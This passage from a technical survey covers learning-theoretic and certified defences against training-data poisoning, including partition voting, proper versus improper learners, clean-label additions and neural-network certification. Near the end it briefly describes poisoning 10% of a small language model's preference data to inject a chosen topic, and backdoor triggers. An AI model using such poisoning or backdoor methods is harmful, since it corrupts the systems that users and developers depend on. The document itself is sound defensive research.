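The vote is not one of the learners in the first row. At η = 0.1%, each voter trains on about 143 examples, however large n is, so on some distributions the vote's clean error does not go to zero.

This limit on its accuracy protects it. A short arc with unusual labels may be an attack, or it may be genuine, because the true boundary could be the tilted plane. A learner that always fits such arcs becomes very accurate on clean data but has no defence against the attack, while one that ignores them resists the attack but makes mistakes when they are genuine. Gao and colleagues note that, by the same proof, every robust learner must have a clean error of at least order η on some distribution. For instance, keeping the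 targeted risk on the circles at or below 1/2 requires a clean error of roughly η/6, or 0.17% when η = 1%.

The designer therefore has to choose η before training. If each part contains 143 examples but the attacker controls 1% of the data instead of 0.1%, the 10,000 poisoned examples can affect all 7,000 voters.

### Proper learners for halfspaces

Hanneke and colleagues get a proper learner by replacing the vote with a member of the class that agrees with it wherever the majority is large enough. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues had used the same method in *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021) against attackers who add a limited number of correctly labelled examples.

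The device depends on the projection number of the class. Given a finite collection of hypotheses from the class and a number ℓ of at least 2, an input is clear if fewer than a fraction 1/ℓ of the hypotheses disagree with the majority there. The projection number, k, is the smallest ℓ such that, for every finite collection, some hypothesis in the class agrees with the majority on all the clear inputs. If no such ℓ exists, k is infinite.

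For half-planes, ℓ = 3 is too small. A counterexample uses the three corners of a triangle and a point O inside it. Three half-planes each contain O and a different corner, but neither of the other two corners, and a fourth half-plane contains none of the four points. At each point, exactly one of the four hypotheses disagrees with the majority. One in four is less than a third, so all four points are clear. But the majority labels O as 1 and the corners as 0, and no half-plane can label them this way.

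With ℓ = 4, this cannot happen on any finite set of inputs. By Kirchberger's theorem, if no half-plane matches the majority on all the clear inputs, then there are four clear inputs on which no half-plane matches it. Each hypothesis disagrees with the majority on at least one of these four, so at least a quarter of the hypotheses disagree with it on the same input, which contradicts that input being clear. Half-planes therefore have k = 4, and the same reasoning gives k = d + 1 in higher dimensions. Hanneke and colleagues use k = d, but the difference does not change the order of their bound.

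The proper learner splits the data into about 5kηn parts and trains a support vector machine on each, which finds the separating halfspace with the widest margin. It then outputs a member of the class that agrees with the majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/(2k) of the voters dissent. The attacker can affect at most 1/(4k) of the voters, so the output is correct wherever fewer than 1/(4k) of them would have been wrong on clean data. Each voter now has only about 1/(5kη) examples and an expected error of up to 5kηd. Markov's inequality multiplies this by 4k:

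targeted risk ≤ 20 · k² · η · d

The proper learner's error bound is of order ηd³ for halfspaces. For half-planes it is 960η, compared with 126η for the improper vote, so at η = 0.01% the two bounds are 9.6% and about 1.3%. The true increase in error from staying proper may be smaller or even zero, because the best known lower bound for proper learners here is still the general one of order dη.

A proper learner can do much better when the input distribution is known. Gao and colleagues studied ordinary ERM for inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere in p dimensions, again with boundaries through the origin. If x lies at an angle θ from the true boundary, any halfspace that mislabels x is tilted by at least θ, so it disagrees with the true halfspace on at least a fraction θ/π of the sphere. Each replaced example can reduce the difference between the two halfspaces' training error counts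 by at most two, so for large n the attacker needs to replace about a fraction θ/(2π) of the data.

So x is vulnerable only if θ is at most about 2πη, and at most a fraction 5η√p of the sphere lies that close to the boundary. With p = 100 and η = 0.02%, this bound is 1%. The calculation also provides certificates. If x lies 10 degrees from the learned boundary, the attacker must replace about 1/36 of the data, or nearly 2,800 of 100,000 examples, minus an allowance for sampling error. These certificates hold only if the training examples represent the sphere well, whereas certificates from a vote hold for any training set.

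ERM's clean error goes to zero as n grows, so on the two circles it is one of the learners that an attacker can defeat almost everywhere. There, a tilted plane can cut off any chosen point along with only a tiny share of the data. ERM does better on the sphere because a plane that mislabels a point far from the true boundary also mislabels a lot of other data.

This protection weakens in high dimensions, where most of the sphere lies within an angle of order 1/√p of the boundary. Gao and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, flipping a fraction 20/√p of the labels can raise the targeted risk to at least 99% for any proper learner that works on clean data. In a million dimensions, that is 2% of the labels. They did not show whether an improper learner could withstand this attack.

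### Whether some class defeats every proper learner

For adversarial examples, the 2019 theorem gives a class on which every proper learner can fail and an improper one succeeds. Nobody appears to have found such a class for attackers who replace a fraction η of the training data. If the projection number is infinite, the rule above cannot be used, but another proper learner may still work. In the closest known result, Blum and colleagues showed that for some classes every deterministic proper learner fails when the attacker can add unlimited correctly labelled examples.

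Blanc proved that staying proper adds less error when the attacker does not know the test input. Suppose there are 100 inputs and 100 hypotheses, each of which labels a different input as 1 and all the others as 0. This class has VC dimension 1. The input that the true hypothesis labels as 1 never occurs naturally, and the other 99 are equally likely. The attacker supplies 1% of the training examples and always submits the missing input with the label 0.

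All 100 inputs now appear equally often with the label 0, so the learner cannot determine which one is missing. If it must output a member of the class, even one chosen at random, its expected error is at least 1% for some choice of the missing input. The constant predictor 0 would make no errors here, but it is not in the class.

For this kind of noise, Blanc's improper learner picks at random among majority votes of up to seven members of the class. It gets within any chosen margin of the optimal error, ½ · η/(1 − η), or about 0.5% when η = 1%. Proper learners therefore have about twice the optimal error in this example, even with unlimited data, though that is still only about 1%. This gap arises only because random predictions are allowed. If every learner must output a deterministic predictor, ERM, which is proper, achieves the best possible error for this noise.

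### Agnostic learning and randomness

In the agnostic setting, let OPT be the lowest error in the class without an attack. Hanneke and colleagues show that partitioning, with voters suited to noisy labels, has a targeted risk of at most a constant times (OPT + dη). Ordinary agnostic learning has a stronger guarantee, with error only slightly above OPT, but they prove that no deterministic learner can achieve this under targeted poisoning.

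The proof needs only one input and two hypotheses that disagree on it. The learner then has to predict a coin toss from n earlier tosses, some of which the attacker has changed after seeing the toss to be predicted. Suppose the learner predicts whichever side came up more often. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads is usually within 1,000 of 500,000. The attacker can therefore usually reverse the majority by changing about 0.1% of the tosses, so the learner is wrong almost every time even though OPT is 1/2.

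Every deterministic rule has this weakness at some bias of the coin. It must predict tails after seeing only tails and heads after only heads, or it would fail on a coin that always lands the same way. Its probability of predicting heads varies continuously with the bias, so at some bias that probability is exactly 1/2. Talagrand's inequality then implies that almost every sequence of n tosses is within order √(n log n) changes of one that leads to the opposite prediction. This share of the data shrinks to zero as n grows.

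Chornomaz and colleagues proved that randomised learners can avoid this problem. The lowest excess over OPT that such learners can guarantee is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For the coin, the learner draws about 1/η tosses at random and predicts the majority among them. With η = 0.1%, it draws 1,000 tosses, of which about one is poisoned. One toss changes the majority only if the count is almost tied, which happens about 2.5% of the time for a fair coin.

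For other classes, training on a random subsample may not be stable enough, because a few changes to the subsample could alter the output completely. Chornomaz and colleagues instead use a learner that picks a hypothesis h from a finite list of K hypotheses with probability proportional to e^(−t·L(h)), where L(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong. They set t = √(ln K/η).

Suppose K = 1,000 and η = 0.01%, so t is about 263. The attacker can change each L(h) by at most 0.01 percentage points, which changes the probability that the learner picks any given hypothesis by a factor of at most 1.054. The learner's expected training error is at most 2.6 percentage points above the lowest on the list. A larger t would improve accuracy but give the attacker more influence.

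If the class is infinite, the learner must first make a finite list. It draws about ½√(d/η) examples from the first half of the data and keeps one hypothesis for each way that the class can label them. It then uses the second half to choose among these hypotheses. For d = 3 and η = 0.01%, it draws 86 examples, the probability that any of them is poisoned is below 2%, and the list has fewer than 500,000 hypotheses. The proven bound on the excess error, 36√(dη) · ln(e/(dη)), has a large constant and is below 1 only if dη is less than about four millionths.

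The lower bound also starts with predicting a coin flip. Without poisoning, a good learner must almost always predict tails when the coin's probability of heads is √η below 1/2, and heads when it is √η above. The learner's chance of predicting heads therefore rises by a constant amount as the coin's probability of heads increases across this range of width 2√η, so somewhere in the range it rises by order √η over an interval of width order η. An attacker can shift the coin's apparent probability of heads by about η in either direction, and near that interval this raises the learner's error by order √η.

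With d equally likely coins, the attacker can use the whole budget on the coin that matters and change a share dη of its tosses, which raises the error to order √(dη). The proof draws the biases independently, so the other coins give no information about this one. The proof uses a finite set of distributions, so for every learner at least one of them stays hard at infinitely many sample sizes.

The conversion described earlier, which uses a single random cut-off r, achieves the same rate when the attacker sees the learner's random bits. For a fixed r, the converted learner is deterministic and is vulnerable when the coin's bias is near a particular value. That value depends on r, and the learner draws r after the coin's bias is set. With η = 0.1% and a fair coin, the attacker can reverse the prediction for only about 2.5% of the values of r.

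The learner that picks from a list is proper, and its guarantee includes the realizable setting, where OPT = 0. Every class of finite VC dimension therefore has a proper learner whose targeted risk goes to zero as η does, provided the attacker cannot see the random bits. The bound is of order √(dη), up to logarithms, whereas an improper learner achieves dη. If every proper learner fails on some class, this can happen only when the learner is deterministic or the attacker sees the random bits. The conversion does not settle whether proper learners can succeed in that case, because its output may lie outside the class.

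## Correctly labelled additions that hurt improper learners

An attacker who poisons training data usually relabels or replaces examples. A weaker attacker can only add correctly labelled ones. At the clinic, this attacker would read the 1,000 records on file and then add more genuine records. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) proved that every learner then known to be optimal for all classes of finite VC dimension can become suboptimal after such additions. All of these learners are improper. Plain ERM, which is proper, keeps its guarantee.

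### Monotone corruptions

In this model, n clean examples come from the data distribution. The attacker knows the distribution and the true hypothesis, sees the clean examples, and adds m inputs labelled by the true hypothesis. The learner receives all n + m examples in random order and is judged only by its error on a fresh input, unknown to the attacker, from the original distribution. Larsen and colleagues call these additions monotone corruptions, borrowing a term for changes that seem as if they could only help.

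ERM is safe because a hypothesis that fits the whole pool also fits the n clean examples in it. Uniform convergence bounds the error of every hypothesis that fits those n examples, so ERM's expected error is at most of order d·log(n/d)/n, however many examples the attacker adds.

| Learner | Type | Clean error (order) | Correct additions | Error after the attack (order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Proper | d·log(n/d)/n | Any number | d·log(n/d)/n |
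| One-inclusion graph | Improper | d/n | n | At least 1/4 on a class with d = 1 |
| Hanneke's 2016 vote | Improper | d/n | A constant number | d·log(n/d)/n |
| Bagging | Improper | d/n | A constant number | d·log(n/d)/n |
| Majority of three ERM runs | Improper | d/n | A constant number | d·log(n/d)/n |

### An attack on the one-inclusion graph

Suppose there are 2,000 equally likely inputs, and each input xᵢ has a twin yᵢ that never occurs naturally. Hypothesis hᵢ labels xᵢ and yᵢ as 1 and everything else as 0. The class also contains the constant predictor 0, which is the true hypothesis. The class has VC dimension 1. The learner gets 1,000 clean examples, all labelled 0, and must label a test input xⱼ that is not among them.

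In the one-inclusion graph, the labelling with only 0s has an edge to every labelling that changes a single input to 1. On clean data there is one such edge for xⱼ and about 607 for the training inputs that occur exactly once. At most one of these edges may point away from the true labelling. Larsen and colleagues assume that the learner picks at random among the best ways to direct the edges, so the edge for xⱼ points away from the true labelling about once in 600 times. Since about 61% of test inputs are new, the expected error is about 0.1%.

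The attacker now adds the twin of every training input. If xᵢ is in the training data, hᵢ labels at least two points in the pool as 1, so its labelling is no longer one step away from the true one. Only the edge for xⱼ is left, and its two directions are equally good, so the learner chooses between them with equal probability. Its expected error rises from about 0.1% to about 30%. ERM has an error of at most 0.05% on the same data, because any hypothesis that fits the pool is wrong on at most one of the 2,000 inputs.

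### Exchangeability

Random examples are exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution. Without an attacker, the training examples and the test example are exchangeable, and the leave-one-out arguments for bagging and the one-inclusion graph rely on this.

The twins break this symmetry because every clean training input has one in the pool and a new test input does not. Shuffling the pool doesn't restore the symmetry, because the additions still depend on the training inputs and not on the test input. If the attacker has to choose the additions before seeing the clean sample, the clean examples and the test example stay exchangeable. Larsen and colleagues proved that the one-inclusion graph's expected error is then again at most d/(n + 1), however many examples the attacker adds.

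Voting learners similarly depend on ERM runs on separate parts of the data rarely making the same mistake, but an attacker can cause the runs to do so. Suppose there are 2,000 equally likely inputs with the true label 0, and for every set T of ten inputs the class has a hypothesis that labels only those ten as 1. Each T also has a flag, an extra input that never occurs naturally and that every hypothesis labels 0. A sample of 10,000 examples misses about 13 of the 2,000 inputs on average. The attacker picks ten missing inputs and adds a few copies of their flag. The ERM rule breaks ties badly, returning the hypothesis for T when it sees the flag of T and no input from T.

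In the majority of three, each voter trains on a third of the pool. With six copies of the flag in the pool, there is a more than 99% chance that at least two voters train on a copy. When that happens, the vote is wrong on all ten inputs, which gives an error of 0.5%, five times d/n. This way of breaking ties is contrived, but Larsen and colleagues proved the same loss for an ERM that picks at random among all the hypotheses that fit. Their proof uses a class with 1,000 near-copies of each bad hypothesis.

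The additions hurt votes only modestly. The factor log(n/d) is about 7 in this example and about 12 for a million examples with d = 10, and the error still goes to zero as n grows. A vote errs only where at least half of its voters do, so its error is at most twice their average. If each voter trains on a fixed share of the clean data, the error of a vote over ERM runs therefore stays within a constant factor of the guarantee for a single run. The vote loses its advantage over ERM, but only the one-inclusion graph does far worse than the proper learner.

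### Whether a better learner can repair the loss

Larsen and colleagues left open whether some other learner could recover an error of order d/n. According to *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (Johny, 2026), Mehrotra mostly ruled this out in August 2026 by proving that for every d of at least 2, there are classes on which no learner, proper or improper, can guarantee an expected error below order (d/n)·log(en/d) against unlimited additions. In the hard cases, the attacker can pad the data so that two candidate hypotheses lead to the same pool, although they disagree on an input with a probability of order log(n)/n. ERM is therefore optimal in this model, up to a constant.

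There are two exceptions. When d = 1, an error of order 1/n is still possible, so the one-inclusion graph fails on the twins because of a defect in that algorithm. And if the attacker adds only m examples, some learner has an error of order d·(m + 1)/n. Ignoring constants, this is better than ERM while m + 1 is below log(n/d), or up to about ten additions for a million examples and d = 10.

Some classes do much better than the worst case. Johny shows that additions do no harm if extra correct examples can only shrink the set of inputs on which the learner errs. One such learner, which is proper, returns the smallest rectangle around the points labelled 1. A correct addition can enlarge this rectangle but never push it past the true one. The learner's expected error is at most (21d + 34)/n with any number of additions, or about 0.12% for rectangles in the plane and 100,000 clean examples.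 The same bound holds for every class in which the region that any two hypotheses both label 1 is exactly the region that some hypothesis in the class labels 1. Half-planes don't form such a class, and Johny lists the rate for halfspaces as unknown.

### Consequences for bagged RERM

The proof for bagged RERM also relies on exchangeability. Montasser mentions monotone adversaries as a separate line of research but proves nothing about them, so any claim about how they affect the algorithm is an inference.

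If U(x) contains only x, RERM is ordinary ERM and the algorithm is a form of bagging. Its resamples contain at least about 16% of the pool, and the positions sampled don't depend on the data, so it appears to meet Larsen and colleagues' definition of a majority voter. About 13 copies of a flag would then be enough to remove its logarithmic-factor advantage.

With larger perturbation sets, the damage can be much worse. Combining the flags with the private errors from the 2019 impossibility proof shows this, though neither paper contains the construction. It uses 2,000 equally likely inputs with disjoint perturbation sets and the true label 1. For every set T of 1,000 inputs, a hypothesis labels one private point near each member of T as 0 and everything else as 1. The class also includes the true hypothesis, which labels everything 1. Each T has a flag that every hypothesis labels 1 and that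 the attacker cannot perturb. The VC dimension is still 1.

A sample of 1,000 examples always misses at least 1,000 inputs. The attacker picks 1,000 of the missed inputs as T and adds 20 copies of T's flag. More than 99% of the resamples then contain the flag. If RERM breaks ties as before, almost all voters return the same hypothesis, and the vote has a robust risk of 1/2. On clean data, Montasser's theorem guarantees a robust risk of order 1/n.

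Ordinary bagging has some protection here because a single ERM run has a small error whatever the attacker adds. Bagged RERM lacks this protection, since a single RERM run can have a large robust risk even on clean data. The example requires a contrived tie-breaking rule, and a RERM that preferred the constant predictor would make no errors. But Montasser's theorem holds for every deterministic tie-breaking rule, including this one, so it cannot be extended to data with correct additions without further conditions. Training each voter on one of more than 40 disjoint parts of the data would defeat this particular attack, because the 20 copies could reach at most 20 voters, which is fewer than half.

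### Clean-label attacks on a chosen test input

In the model of Blum and colleagues, the attacker can again add any number of examples, all correctly labelled, but now knows the test input. The attackable rate is the probability of drawing a random test input on which some set of additions causes an error. ERM's average error is still safe, but the attacker can choose where the errors fall.

The choice among hypotheses that fit can matter more than whether the learner is proper. Suppose the class consists of intervals on a line and every true label is 0. If an ERM returns the shortest interval around the points labelled 1, correctly labelled additions cannot make it err. If it instead returns the longest interval that fits, an attacker can make it err on almost any new input by filling every gap except the one containing that input with examples labelled 0.

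Leaving the class can help too. In a version of Blanc's example with 1,001 inputs, each hypothesis labels a different input as 1, and the true hypothesis's input never occurs naturally. After 500 examples, at least 500 of the other inputs are still unseen. To attack one of them, the attacker adds every other input whose correct label is 0. Only two hypotheses then fit, and a proper learner that fits the data must choose between them with no evidence favouring either. For some true hypothesis, its expected attackable rate is at least 1/4. The constant predictor 0 is outside the class and cannot be attacked here. Blum and colleagues also proved that every class of VC dimension 1 has a learner that resists unlimited additions and needs only 2·ln(1/δ)/ε examples, or about 920 when ε and δ are both 1%.

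For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, no learner, proper or improper, succeeds without further assumptions. In a three-dimensional example, the clean data lie on a circle where the true plane cuts a sphere, and every point on the circle is labelled 1. The attacker draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first at the test input, and adds as many random points from it as there are clean examples. The true label of these added points is 0. The training set then consists of points from two touching circles with opposite labels, and the learner has no way to determine which circle holds the clean data. The test input lies on both circles, so the learner is wrong half the time, however many examples it has.

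A margin makes the problem learnable. Suppose the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in p dimensions and none is closer than γ/2 to the true boundary. The learner covers the ball with (2/γ)^p cells so small that no cell contains natural inputs with both labels. It then gives each test input the label of any training example in its cell. In the plane with γ = 1/8, there are 256 cells, and about 260,000 examples are enough for an attackable rate of 1% with 99% probability. In ten dimensions there are about a trillion cells. The resulting classifier is generally not a halfspace, so this learner is improper. Blum and colleagues also give a proper learner for the plane, which searches through directions in a fixed order. The number of examples it needs grows only slightly faster than log(1/γ), rather than as a power of 1/γ.

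The number of examples any learner needs grows exponentially with the dimension, although the growth starts slowly. For γ = 1/8 and an attackable rate of 1%, the lower bound is about 1,300 examples in 1,000 dimensions and about 3.2 million in 2,000.

Support vector machines need exponentially many examples even if the attacker adds only one point. In high dimensions, random points on a half-sphere are almost all far apart, so the attacker can place one example labelled 0 closer to the test input than any training example labelled 1. The widest-margin boundary then puts the test input on the wrong side. Support vector machines are optimal for halfspaces on clean data, so a learner can be optimal and still be vulnerable to these attacks. However, Blum and colleagues proved that any deterministic learner whose attackable rate goes to zero at a uniform rate also avoids the extra log(1/ε) factor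 on clean data, so resistance of this kind does imply optimal dependence on accuracy.

The learner needs far fewer examples if the attacker can add at most t examples. Blum and colleagues split the pool at random into 10t + 1 blocks, run ERM on each and take a vote. With t = 4 there are 41 blocks, and the attackable rate is at most about 2.4 times the average error of a clean voter, by the same counting argument as for partitioning. This takes on the order of dt/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, for every class of VC dimension d. For some classes every learner needs at least order dt/ε examples, so tolerating ten times as many additions takes about ten times as much data.

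## Voting and certificates in trained neural networks

Gao and colleagues say their proof of the partition theorem was inspired by Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence for neural networks that had already been run on images. In this method, which Levine and Feizi designed in 2020, each of the k voters is a network trained on one hashed part of the data. With more than two labels, the certificate is about half the gap between the votes for the winner and the runner-up.

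### Deep Partition Aggregation on images

Levine and Feizi used two standard collections of small images with ten classes each: MNIST, with 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 colour photographs. They hashed each image by summing its pixel values, and the remainder after dividing the sum by k determined which part the image went into.

Another version defends against attackers who can only flip labels. The images are then trustworthy, so a network can first learn features from all of them without labels. Each voter starts from these shared features and learns only from the labels in its own part of the data.

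In the table, the median certificate is the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Data and attack | Voters | Training labels per voter | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any change | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, any change | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
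| CIFAR-10, any change | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, any change | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, any change | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| CIFAR-10, label flips | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

Altering an image counts as two changes, so the 509 changes on MNIST cover 254 altered images, or about 0.4% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 the best figure covers only four altered images. With 1,000 voters there is no median certificate, because the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images even without an attack.

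The difference comes from how much data a voter needs. A network trained on twenty MNIST digits does much better than guessing, while one trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs is still wrong 44% of the time. Sharing features between voters removes most of this problem, so the label-flipping version can use 1,000 voters on CIFAR-10 and lose little accuracy. On the easier task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, a specialised version certified every correctly classified image, 95.5% of the total, against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. That is close to half, the point at which the labels would stop being informative.

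The votes are also far more accurate than the counting argument behind the partition theorem guarantees. With 1,200 parts on MNIST, voters are wrong 23% of the time, so the argument guarantees only that the vote is wrong on at most 46% of images, even without poisoning. The measured error was about 4%. With 3,000 parts, the average voter is wrong slightly more than half the time, so the argument guarantees nothing, but the vote was wrong on less than 7% of images. The guarantee is loose because it covers the case where all the errors fall on the same images and agree on the same wrong label, while real voters spread their errors over many images and nine wrong labels.

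### The cost of splitting the data

Based on Levine and Feizi's timings, training the 3,000 MNIST networks takes about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor. The networks can be trained independently, so more machines would shorten this, but every prediction still requires running all 3,000 networks.

The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid. On a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes, going from 50 voters to 100 reduced the vote's accuracy from 89% to 56% and the median certificate from 20 changes to 4, because the 100 voters were too weak to agree.

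Networks that learn from graphs have even less data to divide. Gosch and colleagues tried plain partitioning on Cora-ML, a dataset of research papers linked by citations. When they divided the links among more than about 30 parts, the vote became less accurate than a network that ignores links. Their improved method generally restores accuracy to between 70% and 80%. If an attacker can poison both labels and links, though, the method can use only about ten parts, and it certifies hardly any predictions against even one change.

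*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets more out of the same data by splitting it into small parts and giving each part to several voters. Suppose a clinic splits its records into 30 parts arranged in a circle, and each of 30 voters trains on three neighbouring parts. Each voter sees a tenth of the records, as it would if ten voters each trained on a separate part, but adding or removing one record can now affect three voters instead of one.

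This can still help, because the attacker can no longer pick the affected voters one at a time. Suppose the votes around the circle repeat the pattern healthy, healthy, sick, so "healthy" leads 20 to 10. Any three neighbours include one that already votes "sick", so a change can turn at most two votes and shrink the lead by four. "Healthy" still leads after two changes, so the certificate is 2. Ten separate voters split 7 to 3 would give a certificate of only 1, but would need a third as many training runs. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* holds, such schemes can improve on plain partitioning with the most data-efficient learner by at most a constant factor.

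Certificates can greatly understate how well a vote holds up against attacks used in practice. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested this on OLMo-1B, a small language model, by poisoning 10% of its preference training data to inject a chosen topic into its responses. When the topic was Starbucks, the attack succeeded 37.1% of the time against a single model and 3.0% against 20 models voting on each token. When the topic was Trump, the vote reduced the success rate from 47.0% to 1.9%. Counting votes cannot explain these reductions, because ten poisoned examples, each in the training data of a different model, could already decide a vote among 20 models. The result is therefore evidence about one attack, and a different attack might do better.

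### Counting the flips that each voter can withstand

The certificates so far assume that one poisoned example is enough to change a voter's prediction, which is often far too pessimistic when the voter has trained on thousands of examples. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) replace this assumption with a calculation for each voter.

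Suppose ten voters all label a patient healthy. Five changed votes would create a tie, so counting votes alone gives a certificate of 4. But if changing any one vote takes at least 40 flipped labels, a tie takes at least 200, and the certificate rises to 199. When some votes take more flipped labels to change than others, the attacker's best plan is to target the set of votes that changes the outcome with the fewest flipped labels. With more than two classes, finding that set becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which the method solves in polynomial time.

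On CIFAR-10, ten voters reached a median certificate of 219 label flips, although counting votes alone could never certify more than five. A vote over 1,000 models of the same kind reached 173. On MNIST, 12 voters reached 356 flips and 1,200 voters reached only 82. Levine and Feizi had certified 392 flips on CIFAR-10 in 2020, well above 219, using 1,000 linear classifiers on the same features. Their standard was also slightly stricter, because the medians above cover only correctly classified images.

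The advantage of few voters also depends on regularisation, a training penalty that discourages heavy reliance on individual examples. More voters helped when the penalty was weak, but when it was strong, each model was already hard to change and splitting the data further weakened the vote.

### One model trained on all the data

If ten voters can beat 1,000, a single model might do even better. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested this with a method that calculates exactly how many label flips one model can withstand. The method relies on the fact that a trained, infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as a kernel method, which compares the test input with every training example.

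For a support vector machine with a strong enough penalty, the calculation is simple. Every training example gets the same weight whatever its label, so the prediction depends only on the sign of

y₁·Q(x₁, x) + y₂·Q(x₂, x) + … + yₙ·Q(xₙ, x)

where each label yᵢ is +1 or −1, and Q(xᵢ, x) measures how similar the network finds example i and the test input x. The attacker does best to flip the labels that contribute most to the current prediction. If the terms are 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, −1 and −1, they add up to 9. Flipping the first label reduces the total to 3 and flipping the second reduces it to −3, so the prediction can withstand one flip.

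On CIFAR-10, a single model of this kind still had some certified predictions at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. Levine and Feizi's vote could certify no predictions beyond 500 flips. On the digits 1 and 7, a related single model had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of flips where the certified accuracy of the best vote over models of the same type had fallen to zero.

These results suggest that resisting poisoned labels doesn't require splitting the data. They don't contradict the partition theorem, which must hold even for learners as fragile as a line that two flipped labels can move. A strong penalty rules out that kind of fragility but reduces accuracy somewhat. The sum above is also a kind of vote, taken over training examples instead of trained models.

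The method covers only flipped labels, and its inputs are features that another network has already learned from trusted images. The CIFAR-10 model has one hidden layer with no nonlinear step, so it is a linear function of those features. For a real network whose narrowest layer has w units, the predictions can differ from the idealised ones by order ln(w)/√w, so the certificates are exact only as w goes to infinity. To certify networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues combined their vote with bounds on the training process.

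### Nearest neighbours and ordinary networks

The nearest-neighbour rule is an older way of voting over training examples. It labels a test input by a vote among the K training examples closest to it, so its certificate also comes from the margin. If 70 of 100 neighbours of a digit are sevens and 20 are ones, an attacker has to replace at least 25 of the neighbours to create a tie.

Gao and colleagues measured this on MNIST. The number of replacements needed grew almost in proportion to K, while accuracy on clean data fell slightly. With a large K, the rule still classified about 80% of test digits correctly when the attacker could replace 100 of the 60,000 training examples, chosen separately for each digit.

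No such formula exists for the other models Gao and colleagues tried: logistic regression, a two-layer fully connected network, a two-layer convolutional network and AlexNet, a larger convolutional network. They attacked these by adding copies of the test image to the training data, all with the model's second most likely label. The networks were more accurate than nearest neighbours on clean data but lost more accuracy under attack. A model flexible enough to fit unusual examples may also fit the poisoned ones, which would explain this result, but a comparison of a few models on one dataset cannot establish the cause.

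Two common forms of regularisation, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and a penalty on large weights, each made the fully connected network more accurate on clean data but less accurate under attack. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found the opposite for strongly penalised kernel models. The experiments differ in the model, the attack and the strength of the penalty, so regularisation can't be called a defence or a weakness in general.

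### Bounds on the whole training run

Another approach leaves both the model and the training algorithm as they are, and works out every set of weights that an attacker could have produced. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, keep a lower and an upper bound for every weight in the network. Training normally moves the weights in small steps, each based on the average gradient over a batch of examples. The method instead calculates the smallest and largest step that the attacker could cause:

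1. For each example in the batch, bound its gradient over all the weights that are possible so far.
2. Find the n examples whose gradients the attacker could push furthest, and assume that the attacker changes those.
3. Average the results over the batch and widen the bounds on the weights accordingly.

After training, a prediction is certified if every set of weights within the bounds gives the same label. If the attacker can replace examples with anything, the method must also cap the size of each gradient, because otherwise a single extreme example could move the weights without limit.

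This usually takes less than twice as long as normal training, but the bounds can be very loose because they treat each weight separately, as if the attacker could choose the worst n examples for one weight and a different n for the next. The bounds also get looser with every training step. Useful guarantees therefore tend to require large batches and short training, and they weaken in larger networks and in tasks with many classes. However, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) points out that the guarantee covers an attacker who can poison n examples in every batch, which is a stronger attacker than one limited to n examples overall.

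The best results come from adjusting the last layers of a network already trained on trusted data. One test used retinal scans and a network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 units. Each batch contained 6,000 scans, half of them from a disease class that might be poisoned. About 600 of those 3,000 labels had to be wrong before the certified accuracy fell to that of the original network, which had not been trained on the disease.

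In a direct comparison on MNIST with flipped labels, voting gave stronger guarantees for every number of flips but took far longer to run. The 2025 paper reports about 20 hours for the 3,000 voters and a few seconds for its own method. Levine and Feizi's timings for the label-flipping version add up to about 8 hours, not counting the shared features.

Much tighter bounds are possible for tiny models. For a classifier with ten weights, trained on 128 points of which one might have a flipped label, the fast method took 2.2 seconds and gave bounds with a total width of 339.7. Describing the training run exactly and using an optimisation solver reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

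*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the remaining looseness in the certified bound by putting the attack, the training steps and the final test into a single optimisation problem. Its solution is both the worst possible attack and a proof that no attack does more damage. If the solver runs out of time, its best bound so far is still a valid certificate.

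The models were single linear layers trained on between 80 and 320 examples. On 100 points in the plane, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only when the attacker flipped five labels or fewer. The faster bounding methods could not certify any accuracy on datasets this small. Exact certificates also apply only to one starting point and one order of the training data, so retraining with a different random seed requires a new calculation.

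These methods all assume that the attacker poisons the data before training starts. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) cover an attacker who watches a model learn and adapts the attack in response, but they can calculate their bounds only for linear classifiers and for estimating an average.

### Attacks on both the training data and the test input

In a backdoor attack, someone poisons the training data so that a trigger, such as a small sticker in a photograph, causes an error when it appears in a test input. A vote among models trained on separate parts of the data also offers some protection here, because its certificate applies to any input, including one with a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the necessary condition that the trigger must not fool a model trained on clean data,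 because a trigger that did would be an ordinary adversarial example.

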